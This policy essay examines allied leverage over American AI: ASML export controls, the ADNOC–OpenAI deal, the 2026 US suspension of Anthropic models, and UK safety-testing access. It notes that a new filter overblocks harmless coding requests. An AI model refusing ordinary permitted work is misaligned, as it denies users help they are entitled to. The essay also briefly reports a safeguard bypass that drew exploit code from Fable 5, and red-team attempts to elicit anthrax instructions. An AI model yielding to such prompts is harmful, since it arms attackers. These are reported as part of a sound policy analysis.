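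The most recent Emirati agreement on models is commercial. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI, G42 and the state oil company ADNOC announced a multi-year partnership. According to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026), ADNOC will be the first energy company to use OpenAI's Frontier platform, which it wants for coordinating production and trading. It expects to prepare in hours plans that used to take months. Such a deal gives ADNOC a service from OpenAI, but Washington would still decide whether OpenAI could keep providing it.

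The partnership closely resembles the industrial integration that Leicht recommends for Europe, and ADNOC starts from a better position than many manufacturers would. It already has ENERGYai, a system it developed with the company AIQ around a 70-billion-parameter language model. The system draws on more than 50 years of ADNOC's data. If ADNOC keeps improving ENERGYai, it will have an alternative when the OpenAI contract comes up for renewal.

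## Dutch lithography machines: the ally as supplier

A country that hosts data centres can raise the price of their electricity, but it depends on others for the chips inside them. The Netherlands is further up the supply chain. Nobody can make the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, so American AI depends on the Netherlands even though most of the chips come from Taiwan. The critics of Vernon's model would expect this leverage to last, because ASML's technology keeps changing and its customers still need the company after they buy a machine. Since 2019, however, the Netherlands has mostly used its control over ASML's exports to meet American requests.

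### The only maker of EUV machines

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers by projecting light through a patterned mask, or reflecting it off one, onto a light-sensitive coating. The chipmaker washes away the parts of the coating that the light has softened, etches the surface underneath with a corrosive chemical, and repeats the process layer by layer. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. ASML's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and can make chips down to the 7-nanometre process. Its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, for processes of 5 nanometres and below.

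EUV light is hard to produce and steer. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a case study by Dylan, a Harvard scholar who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how the machines do both. A laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, hitting each one twice and heating it to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb the resulting light, so the machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make.

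ASML owes its monopoly partly to American decisions. In 1996 Congress cut funding for EUV research, and the chip maker Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML joined in 1999 and won a licence to make the machines, while tensions with Japan kept out its rivals Nikon and Canon. Two years later it bought the leading American lithography company, making it the only lithography company with access to the American patents. Developing EUV has since cost tens of billions of dollars by some estimates. Canon has worked on a method that stamps patterns onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out. China had a prototype EUV machine by December 2025, according to ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck*, though it was not yet commercially viable.

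Buyers also depend on ASML after delivery. Its engineers work in customers' plants, and they can learn some repairs, such as rewiring the nozzle of the light source, only by doing them. Customers also need spare parts and software updates. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields (the share of chips that work) at Chinese plants would decline within 12 to 18 months. A chip maker that moves to a newer process usually has to buy newer machines.

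### The licence that lapsed in 2019

ASML had a Dutch licence to ship its first EUV machine to China when American officials began lobbying against the sale in late 2018. They first looked for a way to block it themselves, but NL Times (2020) reports that they could not. American rules applied to a foreign product only if American parts made up more than a certain share of it. eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography* gives the share as 25%, though it wrongly attributes the rule to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on sensitive exports.

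The Americans therefore had to persuade the Dutch, which took at least four rounds of talks. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019. The licence expired unused at the end of that month, and the Dutch government did not renew it, as Alper reported in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. In July a White House official gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China could do with the technology. The US ambassador later publicly confirmed the pressure, according to DutchNews' *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

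A Dutch spokeswoman said that licences were a matter for the government's "sovereign discretion". This was legally true in 2019, and Washington needed Dutch consent. The press accounts describe American pressure but no Dutch request for anything in exchange.

### From EUV to older machines, 2022–2024

Chinese chip makers turned to DUV machines, which ASML could still sell them. They can make advanced chips on this older equipment by exposing each wafer several times, although this raises cost and waste. The Chinese company Huawei gets its Ascend AI chips this way. Washington then wanted to restrict DUV machines too.

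In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment to China and asked its allies to follow. President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Rutte in January 2023, and his national security adviser reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch later that month. The Dutch government issued its rules in June, and from September ASML needed a licence to export its NXT:2000i and newer DUV machines. The former American and Dutch officials whom Dylan interviewed generally agreed that the Netherlands would not have acted on this timetable without American pressure.

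Dutch licences let ASML keep shipping into January 2024, and it hurried to deliver before the restrictions tightened. It reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November, and China's share of its DUV immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. American officials thought these deliveries broke the deal. The Dutch then partly revoked the licence for two models, as ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) announced on New Year's Day.

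In October 2023 the United States stopped waiting for Dutch consent and claimed authority over exports of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, to advanced Chinese plants. It cut the permitted share of American parts for these exports to zero. A €50 million machine with €5 million of American parts, or 10%, would have been exempt under the old threshold but not the new one. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*.

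In September 2024 the Netherlands added both models to its own export control list. Under American rules, this allowed ASML to apply for export licenses in The Hague instead of Washington, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The Dutch government stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that officials would judge each application separately and that the measure was "not an export ban".

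The Dutch government also had to decide about machines that Chinese customers already owned. In August 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the government would let some servicing licences lapse at the end of the year. The foreign ministry indicated in September that it planned no additional limits, but confirmed that ASML needed a licence to supply parts and software updates for restricted machines it had already sold, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*. The United States tightened its controls again on 2 December, and the Dutch later brought their rules into line, as NL Times reported.

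### The MATCH Act of 2026

In April 2026 members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make chip equipment 150 days to match American restrictions on China. If they did not, the United States could apply its own rules to their machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill would also have stopped ASML from servicing the more than 300 DUV machines thought to be running in China.

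The Dutch resisted this time. Their trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied Congress in June. He told Bloomberg that export controls had to be voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, raised the bill with Trump, and by mid-November the Dutch government had formally rejected it. But on 3 December the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to add it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the new text makes one concession, requiring companies to get American permission to service restricted machines instead of banning the work outright.

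China provided a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. Its finance chief warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, or more than €4.5 billion on the 2025 figures. The figure usually cited for ASML's servicing in China is only $1–1.5 billion, so his estimate probably includes machines that Chinese customers would stop buying.

### What the Netherlands received

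| Dutch step | What came with it | What it was worth |
|---|---|---|
| Let the EUV licence lapse, 2019 | Nothing publicly known | Unknown |
| Restricted newer DUV machines, 2023 | The United States had restricted its own toolmakers first | A real cost to American firms, but Washington also wanted these limits for their effect on China |
| Restricted two older DUV models, 2024 | Licensing returned from Washington to The Hague | The Dutch regained the decision by adopting American rules |
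| Opposed the MATCH Act, 2026 | A proposed servicing ban became a licence requirement | Not yet law, and Washington would issue the licences |

The American restrictions of October 2022 are the best candidate for a concession. Alan Estevez, who ran American export policy, publicly called them a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would also bear costs. They also addressed a Dutch complaint that American equipment was helping Chinese firms manage without EUV machines. Dylan suggests that the American rule of October 2023 also protected the Dutch government from Chinese retaliation, because the government could blame Washington for the lost sales.

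No known term of the January 2023 deal gave the Netherlands a claim on American AI models or chips, though the deal is unpublished and may contain other terms. The Dutch were bargaining to limit their losses in China, and they seem to have treated their cooperation as part of a wider alliance. Ghori, in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI’s future*, argues that they accepted lost sales assuming that the United States was a reliable partner.

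### Why the chokepoint was hard to use

ASML depends on the United States almost as much as the United States depends on ASML. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, and other American sites make inspection tools and do much of its research. ASML makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and they run on American-designed chips. Washington can also use its foreign direct product rule to control goods made abroad with American technology or software. One former official described this rule to Dylan as a "pistol on the table".

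The Netherlands also relies on American military power. A 2024 Reuters analysis, *Dutch set to comply with US demands on China exports*, says the government had to weigh its answer on servicing the machines against the risk of weaker American support for Ukraine and other Dutch security priorities. Frans-Paul van der Putten, of the Dutch think tank Clingendael, said the United States would probably have less leverage over Dutch technology exports if it played a smaller part in NATO.

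Complying with Washington also carries risks. China has adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, and it could restrict exports of raw materials that European industry needs. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* urges the Dutch to consider these risks before accepting further controls. Losing Chinese customers would also make ASML more dependent on the United States and its allies, which would weaken Dutch leverage. Those customers could be hard to win back, because the Netherlands could restore a licence in a week, but by then they might have spent years building a substitute.

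A threat to withhold machines from the United States would be even harder to carry out. American AI companies get their most advanced chips mainly from TSMC, so the Dutch would have to stop deliveries to Taiwan and probably to South Korea, which have done nothing to deserve it. The machines already there would keep working for a while. Dylan found that no former American official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back the foreign direct product rule. The officials mostly cited Biden's commitment to alliances, though some worried that allies would design American parts out of their products.

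Dylan concludes that ASML yields little leverage by itself, and that a chokepoint helps only if losing it would hurt the leader more than the ally and the ally can survive retaliation. The evidence comes from a few weeks of interviews, and former officials have little reason to admit that a small ally worried them. The Dutch also never threatened to use ASML as leverage, so the episode shows that ASML did not worry Washington in advance, but not that a threat would have failed.

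The even-split rule from the first worked example gives a more exact answer. Suppose the two countries have 200 to share and each would get nothing without a deal, so each receives 100. If a breakdown stopped Dutch deliveries, and the Netherlands lost 60 and the United States 100 as a result, the Dutch would get 100 + (−60 + 100)/2, or 120. If the United States also retaliated, and the Netherlands lost another 80 and the United States another 10, the fallbacks would be −140 and −110, and the Dutch share would fall to 85. With the same retaliation but no chokepoint, the Dutch would get only 65. The chokepoint is worth 20 to them in either case, which isn't enough to offset American retaliation, so a bargainer who ends up with poor terms may still have had useful leverage.

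### The case for chokepoints

Many policy researchers still recommend that middle powers seek their own equivalent of ASML. Chatham House presents specialising in one part of the AI supply chain as a way to gain influence and uses ASML as its model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* advises governments to keep such positions as a deterrent within alliances instead of using them routinely, and this advice fits the Dutch experience better.

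In an essay on what becomes scarce when intelligence becomes cheap, Anton Leicht advises allies to find a sector that is a bottleneck between progress in AI and its effects in the physical world, then make it as competitive as they can. His examples include lithography, robotics, industrial data and manufacturing capacity. He thinks such a sector gives AI companies a reason to sell to the ally and gives the leader a strategic reason to keep the ally supplied.

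In his strategic argument, Leicht treats AI as a multiplier of what a country can already do. Suppose the United States has an industrial capacity of 100, its allies have 60, and AI triples the output of both. The United States can then draw on 480 with its allies and 300 without them. The allies' contribution grows from 60 to 180, so better AI makes them more valuable. But if AI also helps the United States build another 60 of its own capacity, the country can reach 480 alone. The allies would still add something, but Washington would need them less. Leicht doubts this would happen quickly, especially if the great powers are concentrating on the AI race.

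Leicht was more cautious in his 80,000 Hours interview with Reed (2026), who summarises the approach as "an imperfect fix" because the United States would keep more leverage and have a reason to rebuild its own industry. Leicht warned that Washington could retaliate through tariffs, intelligence sharing or European security, and that no clever AI policy could prevent this. He was discussing a plan for allies to build their own frontier model, but the same methods would work against a country that withheld lithography machines.

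Whether a chokepoint is worth having also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes four scenarios, called Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World. They differ in how fast the frontier advances and in the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the leading models and cheap or freely downloadable ones.

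In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and the gap between the leading systems and the rest is large. One company or a few have systems that others cannot copy, and the United States has the ability and the incentive to restrict access to them. A country without such a system may do best to control something the American supply chain needs. If the gap is small, an ally can use a cheap model that is nearly as good, so it has less to fear from being cut off and less need to bargain.

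The Carnegie researchers think chokepoints are valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. The Dutch case suggests a problem, because the United States would also have the most to gain from coercing its suppliers in Chokepoint World. It held back the foreign direct product rule from 2022 to 2024 out of regard for its allies, but might not do so again if it thought its AI lead was at stake. Programmable Mutter's *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* describes a scenario by European researchers in which the Pentagon comes to see losing control of ASML's machines as a threat comparable to nuclear proliferation. Washington might then try to impose joint control over the company.

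### Chips in return for access

Tom Davidson's plan, written for Forethought, would have middle powers openly use this supply chain as leverage. They would keep supplying the United States with advanced chips in return for continued access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far outside what governments would now consider, but he expects that to change as they realise how much AI matters to their security.

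Under the plan, each side keeps supplying the other, so either can stop if the other does, and neither has to rely on a court. The threat to turn to China is the plan's weakest part, at least for the Netherlands. ASML could not easily build EUV machines for China without light sources from San Diego, and the Dutch would be strengthening a country they see as a security risk. Taiwan could hardly strengthen a government that claims its territory. The threat would be more believable if several allies made it together, but Germany, Japan and South Korea would each have to accept the risk of American retaliation.

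Davidson also considers what would happen if the United States developed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and no longer needed its allies. He suggests that they demand "kill switches" in American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if they lost access. This would give the allies a hostage, as a host government has in Vernon's model, but on the leader's own territory. An American president seems unlikely to agree, since an enemy might also learn to use the switches. Davidson also proposes that the allies insist that any superintelligence refuse to attack or dominate other countries. He argues that the longer they wait, the less leverage they will have, because the United States will have pulled further ahead.

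Leicht makes a similar point about chips, models and security guarantees, and expects the terms to get worse as AI expands. Dylan, however, expects ASML, which makes about 70 EUV machines a year, to become a key limit on AI progress as demand for compute grows. If so, the Netherlands' bargaining position could improve for several years before it declines, and a permanent deal signed today would get it too little in return.

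An early promise also has to last until the ally needs it. Britain won a right of consent over the use of the atomic bomb in 1943 and lost it within five years. A Dutch government could instead agree to smaller terms now and renew them with each year's deliveries, so that American access to machines Washington still wanted would depend on those terms. That would work only while the deliveries mattered, so it is important how quickly the United States could replace them.

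### How fast could the United States replace ASML?

ASML began investing in EUV around 1996 and received its first Chinese order for an EUV machine more than twenty years later. China has been trying to manage without the company's best machines since 2019 and has a prototype of its own. The United States would start from a better position in replacing ASML, because the light sources and some of the research are already on its territory. It would still need mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, so Germany holds part of what is usually called a Dutch chokepoint.

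Advanced AI might shorten the work, but only the parts that consist of thinking. Suppose a rival to ASML's machine would take 15 years to develop, with nine spent on design and analysis and six on making parts, running tests and training engineers. AI that did the design and analysis ten times faster would cut the total to 6.9 years. Even if that stage were instant, the United States would have to halve the physical work to replace ASML in three years, perhaps with robots or with simulations accurate enough to replace many of the tests. TSMC's five to seven years for a new process suggest that chipmaking involves a lot of physical work.

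But Dutch pressure would also take effect slowly. If the estimate for Chinese plants also applies to TSMC, the company could keep making chips for a year or more without new machines or engineers from the Netherlands before the loss of maintenance hurt badly. An American government that expected its AI lead to become decisive within that time could ignore the threat, even if ASML were impossible to replace for a decade.

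The advice to allies therefore rests on competing forecasts. Davidson's urgency comes from assuming that American companies will probably build superintelligence, which could leave the United States producing almost all of the world's output (he uses 99% as an illustration). Leicht assumes that AI will improve quickly over the next decade but mainly make existing industry more productive. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the leading powers will still depend on resources and partners abroad, although the gap between them and middle powers may grow.

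China's progress is a further uncertainty. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* interviews Nick Brown, a researcher who favours cutting off DUV exports. According to the interview, China imported roughly 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, and at this rate could approach or match American AI chipmaking within a decade. If that is right, Washington needs Dutch cooperation for years and has a reason to make concessions to get it. If China learned to build the machines itself, Dutch export licences would lose most of their value to Washington, though American AI companies would still need chips made on ASML's machines.

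## Access to frontier models in 2026: the ally as customer

The Netherlands makes something American AI companies need, but most allies deal with those companies mainly as customers. If Vernon's logic carries over to a buyer, an ally's leverage should be greatest before its ministries and firms rely on an American model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign users of its two newest models. In September news broke that the government had asked American companies to delay British official testers' access to new models. The government reversed both decisions within weeks.

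### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public and offered it only for defensive use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The countries included Canada, France, Germany, Japan and India, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Most of the later dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

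| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic widens access to Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | It releases Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners, and Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards, to the public |
| 12 June | The US government orders it to cut off all foreign nationals; it disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
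| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later said that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify software flaws, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government has not published its letter, so outsiders have mostly heard Anthropic's account.

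A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), a vendor's blog post, identifies it as an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act. The department can use such a letter to tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

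Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access to the models too.

### The allied part in the reversal

The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and lost it within days, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). In the House of Lords on 16 June, a British minister pointed to £1.6 billion of planned spending on British AI firms and hardware (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). More than 100 senior American and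 allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

The letter may have helped, but neither Anthropic nor the German Marshall Fund credits an allied government with the reversal. Anthropic negotiated with the US government, trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to work with their testers, and computing power for their research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also attributes the decision to the company's security commitments.

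The administration seems to have wanted a quick end anyway. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that it hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would go back on sale "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026).

American organisations also came ahead of allies when access returned. They regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, while Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over its foreign partners after the controls had ended. By then the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). European governments wanted access to the models best suited to cyber defence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the official agenda for that July's meeting in Ankara to barely mention the issue.

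### What Britain's testers offer

Britain had a better position than most customers because it also supplied a service. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests new models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in which four of the institute's experts tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax.

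The institute has no legal power to demand a model. Its access rests on voluntary agreements with the companies, which *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025) called partnerships. The companies have reasons to agree. The institute's staff include former OpenAI and Google employees, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale. Other governments' institutes and independent testers also use Inspect, its free tool for testing models.

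The institute would be hard for the companies to replace in the United States. Its budget is about £66 million a year, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. Its American counterpart gets $10 million, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Each new model needs new tests, so the companies keep needing the service. If Congress gave the American centre more money, as OpenAI has urged, the British institute would lose leverage as the American alternative grew.

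But the companies value this service more than the White House does. When Anthropic protested against the order in June, it cited the British institute's tests as evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were sound, but the tests had not prevented the order.

### The request of September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, this was a first for an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

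On 24 September Politico reported a likely reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. According to Mint, a senior official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The institute had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release, so any such policy had not previously shut it out. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard.

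The administration made a request, apparently without a formal order, and Anthropic seems to have complied. A company that depends on Washington for export licences and government contracts has good reason to comply. Britain's agreements were voluntary and gave it no legal claim against the administration or Anthropic.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the UK had regained access to new AI models for safety tests. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be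 "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, about the time between the two press reports. Britain had been waiting for Mythos 5.1 since 1 September. The minister did not say whether the institute now had it and named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

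Access has continued since. In early December the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a version of which it had tested before release. The model took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 to solve a cyberattack test that staff had expected to use for months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Britain's cyber security agency warned businesses to reassess their defences at once. Early access is valuable to Britain largely because it allows a few more weeks for this.

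Britain may have made less visible concessions in return for access. Some British politicians want stricter rules for American AI companies, which Washington dislikes, and a government that depends on American goodwill has a reason to delay them. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a G20 pact on AI. He will probably avoid any substantial step when he takes over the group's presidency from Trump this month, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico analysis. Any pact needs American and Chinese approval, so this caution would make sense even if Britain had no testing institute to protect.

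### What a customer sinks

A country that buys access to a model makes a sunk commitment, much as a company does when it builds a mine. Its offices connect the model to their software, train staff to use it and check that the answers meet their rules. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies that lost access to Fable 5 to find every internal tool and automated process that called it. It added that a replacement might need a fresh review of data handling, validation and promises to customers. Some companies' systems adopt the newest model automatically, so those companies may come to depend on it without deciding to.

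Switching costs weaken the customer in later talks, just as the spread of car factories weakened Mexico. Suppose an ally's tax office gets 100 a year in value from an American model and 70 from the best alternative, and serving the office costs the company almost nothing. The company gets nothing if they fail to agree, so a deal creates a gain of 30, and if they split it evenly the office pays 15. The table shows what happens if switching later costs 40, or if the alternative falls behind and is worth only 50.

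| Situation | Office's fallback | Office keeps | Office pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adopting | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| After adopting | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| Not adopted, but the alternative has fallen behind | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Adopted, and the alternative has fallen behind | 10 | 55 | 45 |

The second row shows decline by commitment, and the third shows decline by growth. The office can limit decline by commitment by keeping a second model tested and ready. If this costs 5 a year and cuts the cost of switching from 40 to 10, the office's fallback after adopting is worth 60. It then keeps 80, or 75 after paying for the second model, instead of the 65 it would keep without one.

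AI companies usually charge everyone the same published price, so a government may never be charged 35. Its weak bargaining position is more likely to show in terms other than price. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, and admitted that this hurt it somewhat with customers. The filter it built to satisfy Washington also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Foreign customers had to accept this change although they had no part in the talks that produced it.

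The June cut-off showed little about what happens to a committed customer, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and most customers could return to the one they had used the week before. According to Axios, the research firm Gartner said that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using, and that such a block would probably happen again. A cut-off after a year of use would harm allies far more. The Indian company TCS, for example, plans to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and build products on it for banks, hospitals and governments.

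### Whether foreign sales protect the customer

The companies also depend on foreign customers. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that their growth depends on worldwide adoption, which helps pay for the next generation of models. A long ban would therefore hurt American companies and encourage allies to buy elsewhere, which Washington does not want. The order's short duration and Sacks's eagerness to end it fit this argument.

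However, the order had also taken the model away from Americans, because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. This gave allies some protection in June. Suppose a company earns 60 from American customers and 40 from foreign ones. A ban on foreigners costs it 100 if it can't tell them apart, but only 40 if it can, and then no American voter or business loses anything. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to map which of their users are foreign nationals, and if AI companies build reliable checks, the next ban could cut off only foreigners.

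The return of Mythos 5 hints at what that would look like. Anthropic knew who its few Mythos 5 customers were, so the government was able to approve American ones first. The comparison with Fable 5 is imperfect, because Mythos 5 is also more dangerous and earns much less.

Foreign sales may also protect allies' access only to weaker models. In June foreign customers could keep paying for Claude Opus 4.8, so a ban on Fable 5 did not cost Anthropic all of its foreign income. Chicago Policy Review expects that the best models will normally be reserved for Americans and that allies will get delayed or limited versions, as has sometimes happened with weapons. An ally owns the fighter aircraft it buys, but the seller of a hosted model can change or withdraw it at any time. Under such a system, AI companies would keep most of their foreign revenue, and Washington would lose little by holding back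 the best models.

Anton Leicht told Axios that no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

### Models that Washington cannot switch off

An ally's fallback depends on whether it is bargaining with an American company or the US government. If Anthropic raises its prices, the ally can switch to OpenAI or Google, but the government can restrict access to all three. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If the government restricts access, the ally's fallback is a model from another country or a downloadable (open-weight) model.

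Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and estimates of how far they trail the best closed ones vary:

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
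| Press estimate, late November 2026 | Chinese models after new American controls | Up to 9 months |

The last three figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also cites an index of many benchmarks, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The gap seems to have narrowed into the summer and then widened, but the sources measure different things, and the index changed its method during the autumn.

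How much such a lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If models doubled in usefulness every six months, an ally six months behind would have models half as useful as the leader's, and an ally nine months behind would have models about a third as useful. Most office work doesn't need the best model, and the German Marshall Fund cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. The lag matters more in cyber defence, because an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that the defender's model misses.

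Washington can also make Chinese models a worse fallback for allies. Tom's Hardware attributes the recent widening of the gap between American and Chinese models partly to American rules that closed off rented chips in Asia. Another cause may be that American companies have become better at stopping distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Several Chinese companies deny relying on distillation, but if they do rely on it, an ally that turns to their models still depends indirectly on American ones.

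A downloaded model at least keeps working, which makes it a better reserve than a second American subscription. For this reason, Leicht thinks open Chinese models are an attractive back-up for some uses. But the developer can stop releasing new versions, and Chicago Policy Review warns that Europe would be exchanging its dependence on the United States for a deeper dependence on China. An ally can limit that risk by keeping a Chinese model on its own machines as an emergency reserve, without linking its ministries to a Chinese company's service. American open models are another option. A small one from the company Thinking Machines scores 20 on the same index, equal to a small Chinese rival but far below the frontier.

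### A model built by several allies

Some analysts want allies to pool their money and build a frontier model together, an option that Winter-Levy and his colleagues list among the strategies open to middle powers. If it worked, it would end the allies' dependence. American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion of private investment in 2025, and Britain's £1.6 billion of public spending is less than 1% of that. Comparing public spending with a year of private investment is rough, but even ten allies matching Britain would remain far behind.

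Allies would also have to pay again for every new generation of models. Chicago Policy Review doubts that European governments could coordinate the money, electricity and skilled staff for one generation and then finance the next. It recommends bargaining for enforceable access and building domestic capacity only where losing access would be intolerable. The German Marshall Fund expects a similar split, with European systems handling national security data and American ones serving business. France's domestic intelligence agency has already decided to replace the American data company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, though data analysis software is much easier to replace than a frontier model.

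A pooled project could help even before it caught up with the frontier. In the tax office example, raising the alternative from 50 to 60 is worth 5 a year to the office even if it never switches. Across many offices, that gain might justify the cost of building a good model, but not the cost of trying to keep up with the frontier.

### Commitment, growth or domestic politics

Decline by commitment explains little about the June suspension. Allied customers had hardly begun using the two models, and Washington wasn't reopening a bargain with their governments, because it didn't ask them for anything. Decline by growth explains why the suspension was possible and why it worried allies. American models had become good enough at cyberattacks for Washington to want control of them, and allies had no equivalent. But decline by growth doesn't explain the timing, because that gap had existed for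 some time before the suspension and remained when the controls ended.

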